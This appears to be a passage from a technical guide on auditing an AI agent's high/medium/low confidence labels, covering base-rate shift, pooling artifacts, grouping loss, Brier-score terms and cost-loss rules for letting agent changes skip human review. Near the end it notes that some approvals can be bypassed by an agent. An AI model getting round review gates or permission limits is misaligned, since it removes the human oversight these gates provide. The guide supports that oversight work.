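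*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) tested the formula on Amazon product reviews, using a classifier to estimate what share of a batch was positive. When the true share differed by 50 points between the training reviews and the new batch, counting the reviews the classifier labeled positive gave an estimate that was off by 17 points on average. The formula reduced the error to about 9 points. Its largest errors came when 98% of the training reviews belonged to one class, which is a concern for operators of good agents because their records contain few failures.

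### When the share of high labels misleads

A rising share of high labels can mean that the tasks have become easier or that the labels have become worse. Suppose the share rises from 50% to 65%. The formula gives a base rate of 87.5%, but at least three changes could have caused the rise.

| What happened | Successes labeled high | Failures labeled high | True base rate | Share labeled high | Success rate of the high band |
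|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| The agent got more tasks it can do | 70% | 30% | 87.5% | 65% | 94% |
| An update made the agent more confident | 85% | 45% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| New tasks go wrong in ways the agent doesn't notice | 70% | 60% | 50% | 65% | 54% |

An operator who trusted the formula would expect 94% of high-confidence changes to succeed and might let more changes skip review. If the agent had merely become more confident, only 65% would succeed, and more failures would already be getting past review because more changes were labeled high.

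Researchers often have to assume that error rates carry over to new cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its calibration set contained no pairs of human reviews, so it assumed that the classifier's error rates also applied to them, which it calls "a plausible but untested assumption". For an agent, the assumption is weakest right after an update. Fiedler simulated reusing one model's error rates for another and found that, with a weak grader and a large enough mismatch, the correction made the comparison worse.

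The formula is also useless if the labels barely separate successes from failures. If the agent had labeled 55% of its successes and 45% of its failures high confidence, the denominator would be 0.10 instead of 0.40. With 500 new labels, the margin of error would then be 44 percentage points, even if both percentages were known exactly.

In the extreme case, the signal never varies. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, its automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. No correction can recover the true rate from a gate that passes everything. In a later set of 220 conversations, the gate again reported no failures, although the AI judge behind it had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of them. The gate's result depended only on crashes,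 missing replies and a few fixed checks, not on these notes. An operator whose agent labels everything high should likewise look for a more informative signal, such as the probability behind each label.

An impossible answer is a sign that something besides the base rate may have changed. With the figures of 70% and 30%, no base rate can produce a share above 70% or below 30%, except by chance. With three labels, the operator can also calculate the base rate from each label separately and compare the results. For the eastern Pacific in 2007, the Atlantic figures imply a base rate of 14% from the share of high labels, 27% from low and 58% from medium, while the true rate was 31%. Such a wide spread suggests that something besides the base rate differed, though the medium estimate is unreliable anyway because forecasters used that label almost as often when no storm followed as when one did.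 Agreement would be weaker evidence that only the base rate differed, because an agent can change in ways that leave the three estimates consistent.

### Telling a new base rate from a changed agent

A few new outcomes can distinguish these cases if the operator compares the labels on new successes with those on earlier successes, and does the same for failures. The base rate affects how many successes and failures there are, but not the share of each that the agent labels high.

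1. Compare the current shares of all three labels with the earlier ones, and check the log for any update that calls for a new record.
2. Grade a random sample of recent changes, drawn without regard to their labels or weighted as in a random audit.
3. Calculate the share labeled high among the successes, and separately among the failures.
4. If both shares match the old record, keep the likelihood ratios and use the new base rate to recalculate what each label means. If either has clearly moved, discard the old ratios and start a new record.

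Suppose the team grades 40 recent changes, and 20 succeed. If only the base rate differs from before, about 14 of the successes and 6 of the failures should have high labels. If the new tasks go wrong in ways the agent doesn't notice, as in the last row of the table above, about 12 of the failures should have high labels. If each failure still had a 30% chance of a high label, as before, 12 or more of the 20 would have one only 0.5% of the time, so 20 failures can be enough to reveal the problem.

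That calculation treats the 30% as exact. If the 30% came from only 20 earlier failures, six of them labeled high, Fisher's exact test gives 5.5% instead of 0.5%, so the same new outcomes are weaker evidence of a difference.

An agent that has become more confident about everything is harder to detect. The team would expect high labels on 17 of the 20 successes and 9 of the 20 failures. Under the old rates, each count would have about an 11% chance of being at least that high. Together, the two counts are about nine times more likely under the new rates than under the old ones. A running score like the one described earlier, with an alarm at 20, would need about 54 outcomes on average to detect this change. Until then, a lack of clear evidence doesn't prove that the agent is unchanged.

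*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) uses the same separation to build tests that update as data arrive. In its example, a clinic distinguishes colds, flu and Covid-19 by their symptoms. An epidemic changes how common each disease is, while a new variant can change the symptoms of one disease. One score tracks the accumulated evidence for the first kind of change, and another does so for the second kind. On 9,298 handwritten digits, the score for changed frequencies passed $10^{18}$ and the score for changed appearance reached about $10^{10}$, so both kinds of change had probably occurred.

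A rise in the share of failures labeled high could come from a change in the agent or in the tasks. The team can investigate by giving the current agent some old tasks again, in a copy of the system as it was before the original attempts. If the agent now labels its failures on those tasks high more often than it used to, the agent has changed. If its labels and results look the same, the new tasks are the more likely cause. The agent should attempt each task several times, because its label and its success can vary between attempts.

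### Skill that comes only from pooling

Differences in base rate can also make useless labels look informative. Suppose an agent works in two code bases, and its labels are unrelated to whether a change succeeds in either one, but it says "high" more often in the easier one. When the results are pooled, changes labeled "high" will tend to succeed more often than the rest.

| Code base | High | Succeeded | Medium or low | Succeeded |
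|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 76 (95%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Hard | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Both | 100 | 86 (86%) | 100 | 59 (59%) |

In the combined row, high-confidence changes succeed 27 percentage points more often than the others, but the label only indicates which code base a change came from, which the operator already knows. A gate that passed every change in the easy code base and none in the hard one would let through 5 failures in 100 changes, compared with 14 for one that passed every change labeled high.

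Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed the same problem in weather forecasting. They imagined two islands where nobody can predict the weather, so each forecast is a random draw from the island's own climate. When they combined the data from both islands, the forecasts appeared skillful on three standard scores. The scores rose as the difference between the two climates grew.

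Hamill and Juras found a similar effect in real forecasts of winter rain across the United States. They used a score that is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but only about 0.28 when they calculated it separately for six groups of places with similar amounts of rain and averaged the results. The forecasts had real skill, but pooling exaggerated it. They warn that such inflation can also hide the difference between a good forecasting model and a mediocre one, which matters to an operator choosing between two agents.

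Their main remedy is to calculate the score separately for each group with a similar base rate and then take a weighted average. With few outcomes, the separate results will be very uncertain. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which they mention with the caution that it assumes independent cases, combines the comparisons within groups into one odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_g a_g d_g / n_g}{\sum_g b_g c_g / n_g}$$

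In group $g$, $a_g$ and $b_g$ are the numbers of successes and failures labeled high, $c_g$ and $d_g$ are the numbers of other successes and failures, and $n_g$ is the total. A ratio of 1 means the label carries no information within the groups. The ratio is exactly 1 for the two code bases, but 4.3 when calculated from the combined row alone.

Hamill and Juras also recommend checking that forecasts without skill score zero. An operator can do this by randomly shuffling the labels within each code base and recalculating the score. Any skill that remains comes from pooling the code bases.

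Pooling over time can also mislead. Combining the two months in the first table gives a success rate of 81% for high-confidence changes, which is too low for the first month and too high for the second.

A likelihood ratio from pooled data can also give wrong predictions when the mix of tasks changes. In the combined row for the two code bases, the agent labels 59% of its successes and 25% of its failures high confidence, a ratio of 2.33, the same as for the agent at the start. If all the work next month comes from the hard code base, the rule predicts that 70% of high-confidence changes will succeed, but only 50% will. The operator should therefore calculate likelihood ratios within groups when there are enough outcomes.

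## What three labels can hide

Useless labels can look informative when results from different code bases are pooled. Grouping different tasks under one label can also make risky work look safe. Suppose 95% of a coding agent's high-confidence changes succeed, above the 90% minimum in the specimen statement. Most of these changes are routine, such as updating a version number, but one in ten involves code unlike anything the agent usually works on.

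| Changes labeled high | Share of the band | Failure rate | Share of the band's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 2% | 36% |
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 32% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 100% |

The claim that at least 90% of the band's changes succeed is true, and the team can support it by grading enough outcomes. If 190 of 200 graded changes succeed, a band with a true success rate of 90% or less would produce a result this good less than 1% of the time. But the band includes unfamiliar changes that fail about a third of the time, and the gate lets them through. If their share of the band rose from 10% to 30%, the band's success rate would fall to 89%, below the 90% minimum.

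A random sample of 60 graded changes would contain only about six unfamiliar ones. The chance that all six succeed is $0.68^6$, or one in ten. It rises to 14% if the number of unfamiliar changes in the sample also varies by chance. More typically, two of the six would fail, along with one of the 54 routine changes. Somebody who looked only at the total of 57 successes in 60 would miss this pattern, but would notice it after splitting the band into routine and unfamiliar changes. If both kinds were equally likely to fail, at least two of the three failures would be among the six unfamiliar changes only 2.4% of the time.

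Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a band like this in real data. They studied a small model, Qwen3-8B, using confidence scores already corrected by topic. On computer security questions, the 87 answers with scores between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with a mean score of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. For 34 of them, the model's written reasoning included several plausible options, and only half of those answers were right. Of the other 53, 91% were right. Both groups had a mean score of 76%. Fedorova and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so a typical band may be less mixed.

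### Two more terms in the Brier score

The three-part split of the Brier score assumes that every task in a band has the same forecast probability. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) gives the two terms to add when the probabilities within a band differ.

Let $p_{kj}$ be the probability the agent gave for task $j$ in band $k$, and let $y_{kj}$ be the outcome. The band's averages are $\bar{p}_k$ and $\bar{y}_k$. The mean of a squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance, so the mean squared error within one band is

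$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_j (p_{kj}-y_{kj})^2 = (\bar{p}_k-\bar{y}_k)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_k(p-y)$$

The variance of a difference splits further:

$$\operatorname{Var}_k(p-y) = \operatorname{Var}_k(y) + \operatorname{Var}_k(p) - 2\operatorname{Cov}_k(p,y)$$

The next step is to average over the bands, weighting each by its number of tasks. The squared difference between $\bar{p}_k$ and $\bar{y}_k$ becomes the calibration error. The variance of the outcomes within bands becomes the uncertainty minus the resolution, because resolution is the part of the outcomes' total variance that lies between bands. Two terms are left over:

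$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{p}_k-\bar{y}_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2 + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\operatorname{Var}_k(p) - \frac{2}{N}\sum_k n_k\operatorname{Cov}_k(p,y)$$

The within-band variance measures how much the agent's probabilities spread out inside a band, and by itself it worsens the Brier score. The within-band covariance, which includes a factor of two, measures how much the agent gave higher probabilities to the tasks that succeeded, and it improves the score. Both terms vanish if the operator replaces each probability with its band's average, so keeping only the labels worsens the score by exactly the covariance minus the variance.

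Here are the terms for the mixed high band under four versions of the agent. In every version, the probabilities average 95%.

| Probabilities the agent gives | Variance term | Covariance term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% for routine changes, 68% for unfamiliar ones | 0.0081 | 0.0162 | 0.0394 |
| 96% for routine changes, 86% for unfamiliar ones | 0.0009 | 0.0054 | 0.0430 |
| 95% for every change | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
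| 97% for a random half, 93% for the rest | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0479 |

The agent in the second row is too confident about unfamiliar changes, but its numbers can still be used to identify them. In the last row, the numbers vary at random, and the label alone would score slightly better. The agent in the third row reports nothing that indicates the mix, so neither new term can detect it.

Stephenson and colleagues tried the split on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface would be warmer than normal at points along the Pacific equator. The forecasts combined seven climate models and had a Brier score of 0.19. With few bins, the three usual terms added up to more than that score. With one bin, they came to 0.25, because calibration error and resolution were both zero, leaving only uncertainty. The two new terms were substantial with five or fewer bins, so they may not be negligible for an operator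 with three labels. But their size depends on the forecasts, and these were fairly skillful.

### Errors that cancel inside a band

Suppose an agent forecasts a 99% chance of success for half of its high-confidence changes and 91% for the other half. The first half actually succeeds 91% of the time and the second half 99%, so every forecast is off by 8 points. The high-confidence label still looks perfectly calibrated, because the average forecast and the overall success rate are both 95%.

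Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that grouping forecasts can never raise the calibration error if there are unlimited outcomes. Let $c(p)$ be the true success rate when the agent says $p$. Within a band,

$$\operatorname{E}\big[(p-c(p))^2\big] = \big(\operatorname{E}[p-c(p)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(p-c(p)\big)$$

The left side is the squared calibration error of the numbers, and the first term on the right is the squared calibration error of the band. The variance can't be negative, so the band's error is never larger than the numbers' error, but it can be much smaller. For any set of bins, Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale where the maximum is 1.

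They also measured the effect in an image classifier, using 25,000 test images. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

Three labels can hide errors, but with few outcomes, the upward bias described earlier inflates the measured error. If an operator moves from three labels to 20 values and the measured error grows, they can't tell without a correction whether the finer bins revealed real errors or added noise.

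If the gate acts only on the label, only the label's own success rate matters, so canceled errors such as swapping 99% and 91% do no harm. They would matter if the operator later decided to pass only changes at 95% or above.

### Differences the agent doesn't notice

A well-calibrated number can also cover very different cases. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a classifier that assigns everyone in a group a 60% risk of cancer. If 60% of the group have cancer, the classifier is calibrated, even if everyone in one half has it and only 20% of people in the other half do. Grouping loss is the variation in true probabilities among cases with the same score.

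Grouping scores into bands adds to this loss. Let $Q$ be a task's true chance of success, given everything anyone could know about it beforehand. Under the Brier score, the variation inside a band splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid \text{band}) = \operatorname{Var}\big(c(p) \mid \text{band}\big) + \operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid p) \mid \text{band}\big]$$

The first part is what the operator would learn from the agent's numbers instead of its label. The second is variation among tasks that got the same number, which a finer scale won't reveal unless the agent starts to distinguish those tasks.

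In the mixed high band, the total is 0.0081 if every change of the same type has the same chance of success. All of it is visible if the agent gives the two types different numbers, and none is if it always says 95%. If the agent recognizes half of the unfamiliar changes and gives them a lower number, about 0.0038 would be visible and 0.0043 would stay hidden. The other unfamiliar changes would be mixed with the routine ones at the top of the band, where an operator would be least likely to look.

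Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated the hidden part, called grouping loss, by splitting cases with similar scores into regions and comparing success rates. This gives only a lower bound, because cases within a region can also have different chances of success. They tested 15 image classifiers on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects, and most had a substantial grouping loss. They found little or none on the ordinary photographs from the standard test. A language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on five topics it hadn't trained on, but there was no evidence of it on the five it had. Recalibrating the scores didn't remove the loss.

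These classifiers are old, and agents may behave differently, but the pattern is a reason to look for mixed bands when an agent's tasks are unlike its training. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same idea to language models' answers, examining how much the error rate differs between subgroups with the same confidence score.

### What rounding cost human forecasters

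Friedman and colleagues ran the largest test of how much accuracy is lost when probabilities are reduced to three levels, using data from a forecasting tournament. From 2011 to 2015, 1,832 people gave probabilities for 380 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers replaced each probability with the midpoint of its third of the scale (17%, 50% or 83%) and calculated how much the Brier score worsened on each question.

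| Forecasters | Mean Brier score before rounding | Mean increase | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 12% | 7% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 6% | 4% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 18% | 11% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 236% | 55% |

Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year of the tournament. They lost the most because they often had good reason to give probabilities near 0 or 100%. If an event has a 99% chance, the expected Brier score is 0.010 for a forecast of 99% and 0.034 for a forecast of 83%. Their percentage loss was also large because their original scores were so low.

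Some of this loss comes from using the midpoint of each range, and an operator can avoid that part by reading "high" as the success rate observed for that label. Friedman and colleagues also tried rounding to the average forecast in each range and report that their findings held, so the midpoints don't explain all of the loss. Rounding to seven equal levels increased error far less than rounding to three, by a mean of 2% for all forecasters.

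For forecasters as a whole, rounding to seven levels slightly improved the median accuracy of the most extreme forecasts but reduced their average accuracy. Rounding makes forecasts less extreme, which helps when a forecaster says 99% too readily and could also help with an overconfident agent.

Rounding an agent's confidence numbers to three labels removes more useful information when the numbers are better at ranking successes above failures. The software reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely do this, so rounding would have removed little. The research agents in Li and colleagues' experiment ranked answers much better, so rounding would have removed more.

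### The case for coarse labels

Stephenson and colleagues note that binning smooths out noise and avoids the problem of rarely used values. With 60 graded outcomes, three evenly used labels get 20 each, while 21 evenly used values get about three each, which is too few to check any of them.

A narrow band also limits how much accuracy is lost by rounding the agent's numbers to their average. If the numbers are calibrated and lie within a range of width $w$, rounding raises the Brier score by their variance, which is at most $w^2/4$. That is 0.0025 for a high band from 90% to 100%, and 0.0225 for a medium band from 60% to 90%, though people review the medium band's work anyway. The limit doesn't cover differences the agent fails to notice. If the agent gives 95% every time in the mixed band, its numbers have a range of zero even though the true chances differ by 30 points.

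Replacing numerical scores with three labels also loses less information because models tend to use only a few round numbers. Dai and Wang measured the variety in each model's scores in bits, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a score. Three labels used equally often would have 1.58 bits. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.2's scores had 1.42 bits and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had 0.95, and only two of the six models exceeded 1.58. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, models used at most 11 levels when they gave numbers, while the scale of words had six levels available.

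More varied confidence ratings don't necessarily give more information about outcomes, but a scale can be too coarse. Dai and Wang compared scales, and all seven models they tested did worst with the coarsest one, from 0 to 5, although the choice of cut-off may explain some of that.

The team can use three labels, which it can test, at the gate and still log the number behind each one. When the high band is narrow, the agent's failure to notice differences between cases is probably a bigger worry than the rounding of its numbers to labels.

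### Looking inside a band

The first check is to compare the top and bottom of a band. The hurricane forecasts show what this can reveal. Under the current ranges, low means a chance of 0 to 30%. Subtracting the counts in the earlier table for 2007–09 gives these approximate frequencies for the forecasts inside that band:

| Forecast | Atlantic | Eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 4% of 985 | 14% of 521 |
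| 20% | about 13% of 275 | about 30% of 234 |
| 30% | about 32% of 162 | about 44% of 105 |
| All low | 9% of 1,422 | 22% of 860 |

The published percentages are rounded, so the middle rows could be off by several points. Even so, a storm was several times more likely after an Atlantic forecast of 30% than after one of 0 or 10%, though all three would now be labeled low.

Such comparisons require many outcomes when success is common. If changes in the top half of a high band succeed 98% of the time and those in the bottom half 92%, the team needs about 200 graded changes from each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 from each, only a gap of more than about 11 points would be distinguishable from chance.

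To find differences that don't show up in the agent's number, the team has to split the band by something else. Type of task is an obvious choice, for example changes to database structure or first changes in a new code base. The tools an agent uses may matter too. After Xuan and colleagues trained their small model to use each tool, its mean confidence in wrong answers was 95 to 97% with web search and 87 to 89% with a code interpreter. A band that mixes the two kinds of work could hide that difference.

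Signs in the agent's reasoning may be even more useful, if the operator can read it. Fedorova and colleagues had a language model check each piece of reasoning for features such as expressing uncertainty or revising an earlier claim. They then grouped the reasoning by these features and corrected the confidence scores within each group. On three of four sets of questions, this gave a better (lower) Brier score than correcting by topic. Grouping by both features and topic lowered the score by 4.5 to 15% compared with topic alone.

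The team should name the types before seeing the outcomes. If each split has a 5% chance of a false alarm, somebody who tries 20 unrelated splits has a 64% chance of getting at least one false alarm. If the team wants to search for splits, it can follow Perez-Lebel and colleagues, who chose regions using half of their data and measured the differences on the other half.

### What subgroup checks cost

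Suppose the team tests whether unfamiliar high-confidence changes meet the 90% minimum. Five or more failures among 20 would count as evidence against the claim, because changes that met the minimum would fail that often only 4% of the time. If the true success rate is 68%, the test has an 82% chance of detecting the shortfall. But a random sample of all high-confidence changes would need about 200 graded changes to include 20 unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar changes do meet the minimum, the team needs at least 29 of their outcomes to support the claim, or about 290 graded changes from a random sample.

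Oversampling the rare type avoids most of this problem. Suppose the team can grade 60 changes and draws 30 at random from each type. To estimate the success rate for the whole band, it weights the rate for routine changes by 0.9 and the rate for unfamiliar changes by 0.1.

| Sample of 60 | 95% margin for unfamiliar changes | 95% margin for the whole band |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with about 6 unfamiliar | about 37 points | about 5.5 points |
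| 30 of each type | about 17 points | about 4.8 points |

Here, oversampling improves both estimates because most failures come from the rare type. If both types had succeeded 95% of the time, oversampling would have widened the margin for the whole band from 5.5 points to about 7.

Each extra type needs its own outcomes and makes the tests stricter. With four types and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the team can allow 1.25% for each test. Refuting the claim for unfamiliar changes then takes six failures in 20 instead of five, and the chance of catching the problem falls from 82% to 66%.

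*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) derives how many outcomes are needed to produce scores that are calibrated within every group. Overall calibration needs a number of outcomes proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the calibration error the operator will tolerate, so halving that error takes four times as many outcomes. When the number of groups can grow as the tolerated error shrinks, calibration within every group needs a number roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$, and halving the error takes about eight times as many. For a small fixed set of groups, the requirement is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ multiplied by the number of cells the groups create. Three overlapping yes-or-no features create up to eight cells, and ten create up to 1,024.

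Auditing labels is easier than producing calibrated scores because the team can check each type of change separately. A database change in a new code base counts toward the checks on both database changes and changes in new code bases, so the team doesn't need grades for every combination. Even so, the opening example has only 12 graded high-confidence changes, too few to check even one type well. The team would do better to use its next 20 grades on the type it worries about most than to divide them among five types.

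## Using the result to decide what an agent may do unreviewed

Suppose an audit finds that 3% of an agent's high-confidence changes fail. Whether those changes should skip review depends on how much damage a failure does and how much work a review takes, so the same failure rate can justify skipping review at one company but not at another.

### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have used a simple model of this choice since the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes somebody who will lose an amount $L$ if bad weather comes and can prevent the loss by spending $C$ beforehand, for example by gritting a road before ice forms. If the chance of bad weather is $p$, doing nothing costs $pL$ on average, so the precaution is worth its price when

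$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

An agent's change should be reviewed if its chance of failure exceeds the cost of a review divided by the loss the review would prevent. If a review costs $20 and prevents a loss of $400, the limit is 20/400, or 5%. A change with a 2% chance of failure should skip review, because its expected loss is $8, less than the cost of the review. A change with a 10% chance has an expected loss of $40 and should be reviewed. The specimen statement defines high confidence as at least 90% success, which is too lenient here but would suit a team whose reviews cost $40 and prevent the same loss.

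Reviewers also miss faults. If they catch only 80% of failures, a review prevents 80% as much loss, and the limit rises to 6.25%.

At face value, the 30 graded outcomes in the opening example don't support the company's gate:

| Rule for the 100 changes | Cost of reviews | Losses from failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $10,300 | $10,300 |
| Review medium and low | $1,000 | $1,700 | $2,700 |
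| Review everything | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

The high band had one failure among 12 graded changes. That observed failure rate of 8% is above the 5% limit, so reviewing everything is cheapest. But without that one failure, the gate would seem to cost only $1,000.

Cost-loss ratios vary widely between users of the same forecast. Richardson cites 2 to 5% for orchard owners and 12.5% for winter road gritting, and explains that nobody can choose a suitable threshold without knowing the user's ratio. Similarly, a single threshold chosen by an agent's vendor suits only customers with similar ratios.

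### Why the gate needs an upper bound

An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Its observed failure rate would then be 0%, which is below any limit above zero, so a rule based on the observed rate would let it skip review however serious a failure might be.

A safer gate uses the upper 95% bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate that the outcomes don't rule out. With no failures, the bound determines how large a loss the team can accept before a $20 review becomes worthwhile:

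| Outcomes, all successful | Upper bound on failure rate | Largest loss at which the team can skip review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about $140 |
| 59 | 5.0% | about $400 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about $2,000 |

Using the bound also guards against the mistake that is harder to notice, because failures in unreviewed work may stay hidden.

The drawback is that good agents wait longer for autonomy. An agent that fails 2% of the time needs about 230 outcomes to have an 80% chance of passing the test. Until it passes, each unnecessary review wastes $12, because the review costs $20 and the expected loss without it is $8.

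*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often gates would pass this kind of test. With a 10% limit and a true failure rate of 5%, a gate needs 179 outcomes for an 80% chance of passing. If the operator has 50 separate gates and wants 95% confidence in all of them together, each gate needs 450 outcomes. If the true failure rate is 9%, each needs 13,407. An agent that barely meets its limit will therefore almost never pass, but the operator loses little by continuing to review its work, because skipping review would save very little per change.

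### Which miscalibration matters

An error in a label's stated probability affects the gate only if the stated and true failure rates fall on opposite sides of the limit. With a limit of 5%, a large error can be harmless and a small one can matter:

| Label and stated failure rate | True failure rate | Gate's decision | Better decision | Cost of the mistake per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 30% | 50% | Review | Review | None |
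| High, 1% | 4% | Skip review | Skip review | None |
| High, 4% | 6% | Skip review | Review | $4 |
| High, 4% | 14% | Skip review | Review | $36 |
| High, 6% | 2% | Review | Skip review | $12 |

In the third row, an error of only two percentage points reverses the decision for every high-confidence change. If the agent makes 500 of those a month, the mistake costs $2,000, or $4 per change. The cost per change is small because the true rate is close to the limit, and it grows as the true rate moves further onto the wrong side.

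The Brier score is a poor guide to how useful labels are at a particular gate. Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!* that the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over always forecasting the base rate, equals the forecasts' average value to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. But an operator usually has one ratio for each kind of task, often a small one.

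In Richardson's example, heavy rain fell in about 2% of cases, and the forecasts had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, where 1 is perfect. But for users with a cost-loss ratio near 2%, the forecasts achieved about 60% of the savings that perfect forecasts would have brought. Labels that identify rare but serious failures could likewise be valuable despite a poor score.

The rule for what an agent may do unreviewed should use the failure rate from the audit, with its upper bound, instead of the probability that the "high" label was supposed to represent.

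### One label, two rules

In the mixed high band, nine in ten changes are routine and fail 2% of the time, while the rest are unfamiliar and fail 32% of the time. The next table compares three rules for 100 such changes. In the middle column, any failure costs $400. In the last column, a failed routine change costs $200 and a failed unfamiliar one costs $2,000.

| Rule | Equal losses | Different losses |
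|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $2,000 | $6,760 |
| Review everything | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Review only unfamiliar changes | $920 | $560 |

When losses are equal, the band's average failure rate of 5% equals the limit, so reviewing everything costs the same as reviewing nothing. Splitting the band cuts that cost by more than half.

If failures cause different losses in routine and unfamiliar changes, the failure rate below which changes can skip review is 10% for routine changes and 1% for unfamiliar ones. Even if the agent improved until both kinds failed 2% of the time, only the routine changes should skip review. The decision should therefore depend on the type of task as well as the confidence label.

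*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a simulation. An agent made 20 tool calls per task, and several gates decided which calls needed extra checks, a trial run in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or human approval. All the gates used the same amount of computing. A gate that ranked calls by their chance of failure allowed a seriously harmful action in 14.8% of tasks and sent 6.9% of calls to a person. Ranking by the chance of failure multiplied by the possible harm reduced harmful tasks to 5.8% but raised the share of calls sent to a person to 12.6%. A rule that also weighed the resources each kind of check uses allowed a seriously harmful action in 7.0% of tasks and sent 8.7% of calls to a person.

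Ranking by possible harm alone allowed the fewest seriously harmful tasks, 4.4%, but it led to more total harm than ranking by the product and needed more approvals. Confidence therefore helped in the simulation, but less than knowing the possible harm. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works instead of measuring it. They assumed that human approval prevents 96% of failures, and real reviewers may do much worse.

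The estimates of harm came from facts such as whether a tool can write data or move money. An operator should also use such facts rather than the agent's own estimate, because an agent that misjudges its chance of success may also misjudge the harm.

When an agent reports low confidence, a system can restart it instead of sending its work to a human reviewer. Li and colleagues found that, in research tasks, restarting an agent after it finished with low confidence worked better than intervening midway.

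### Harm that no track record can rule out

Suppose a faulty change could permanently destroy customer records, at a cost of $10 million. If a review costs $20, the highest acceptable failure rate for unreviewed changes is one in 500,000. A team would need about 1.5 million outcomes without a failure to support that rate, which would take 12,500 years at ten graded changes a month. Even if each review cost $1,000, the team would need about 30,000 outcomes without a failure.

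The cost-loss model is also less suitable here. Richardson notes that it assumes losses have a numerical value and that the user cares only about average expense over the long run. If a single failure could bankrupt a company, the company has good reason to care about more than the average.

For harm like this, the team has to base permission to act unreviewed on restrictions on what the agent can do. If the agent has no access to the live records and a tested backup reduces the worst loss to $4,000, the highest acceptable failure rate becomes 0.5%, and about 600 outcomes without a failure can support that. The team should check the backup separately, since the calculation depends on it.

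Some systems already restrict agents in this way. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work by itself when its user has been away for 30 minutes. Its policy allows inspection, reports, new tools and reversible local maintenance, but excludes payments, publishing and destructive changes to the system. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, lets agents read data and edit files in the user's own working directories without approval. Agents always need approval to submit a job or write files elsewhere.

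Such limits work only if the agent can't get around them. Withholding a password is safer than telling the agent not to use it. Approvals that an agent can bypass, like GitHub's, wouldn't be enough. AWS suggests checking actions against a formally written policy, such as one that bars users in one region from a certain operation. AWS still sees a case for human sign-off when an action is hard enough to reverse.

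### Ways to set the rule

The upper-bound rule uses a fixed limit on the failure rate and a fixed confidence level. If the true failure rate is above the limit, the test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly allowing the agent to act unreviewed. The rule requires a random sample and independent outcomes, and it doesn't account for the money wasted by delays.

A Bayesian rule skips review whenever the expected loss is less than the cost of a review. Expected loss is proportional to the failure rate, so only the mean of the operator's updated belief about that rate matters. With a uniform prior, the mean falls below 5% after 19 successes in a row. With the trusting prior used earlier, it takes 11 successes, and with the skeptical prior it takes 71. The rule minimizes expected cost if the prior is sensible, but the number of successes required depends heavily on the prior.

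Conformal risk control uses past outcomes to choose a cut-off without a prior. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, applied it to agents that operate phones. A separate model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate executes actions with scores up to a cut-off $\tau$. For each of $n$ past actions, let $L_i(\tau)$ be 1 if the action was harmful and the gate would have executed it, and 0 otherwise. The method picks the highest cut-off for which

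$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

Adding 1 counts the next action as a harmful one that gets through. With 100 past actions and $\alpha$ = 5%, the cut-off can let through at most four harmful ones.

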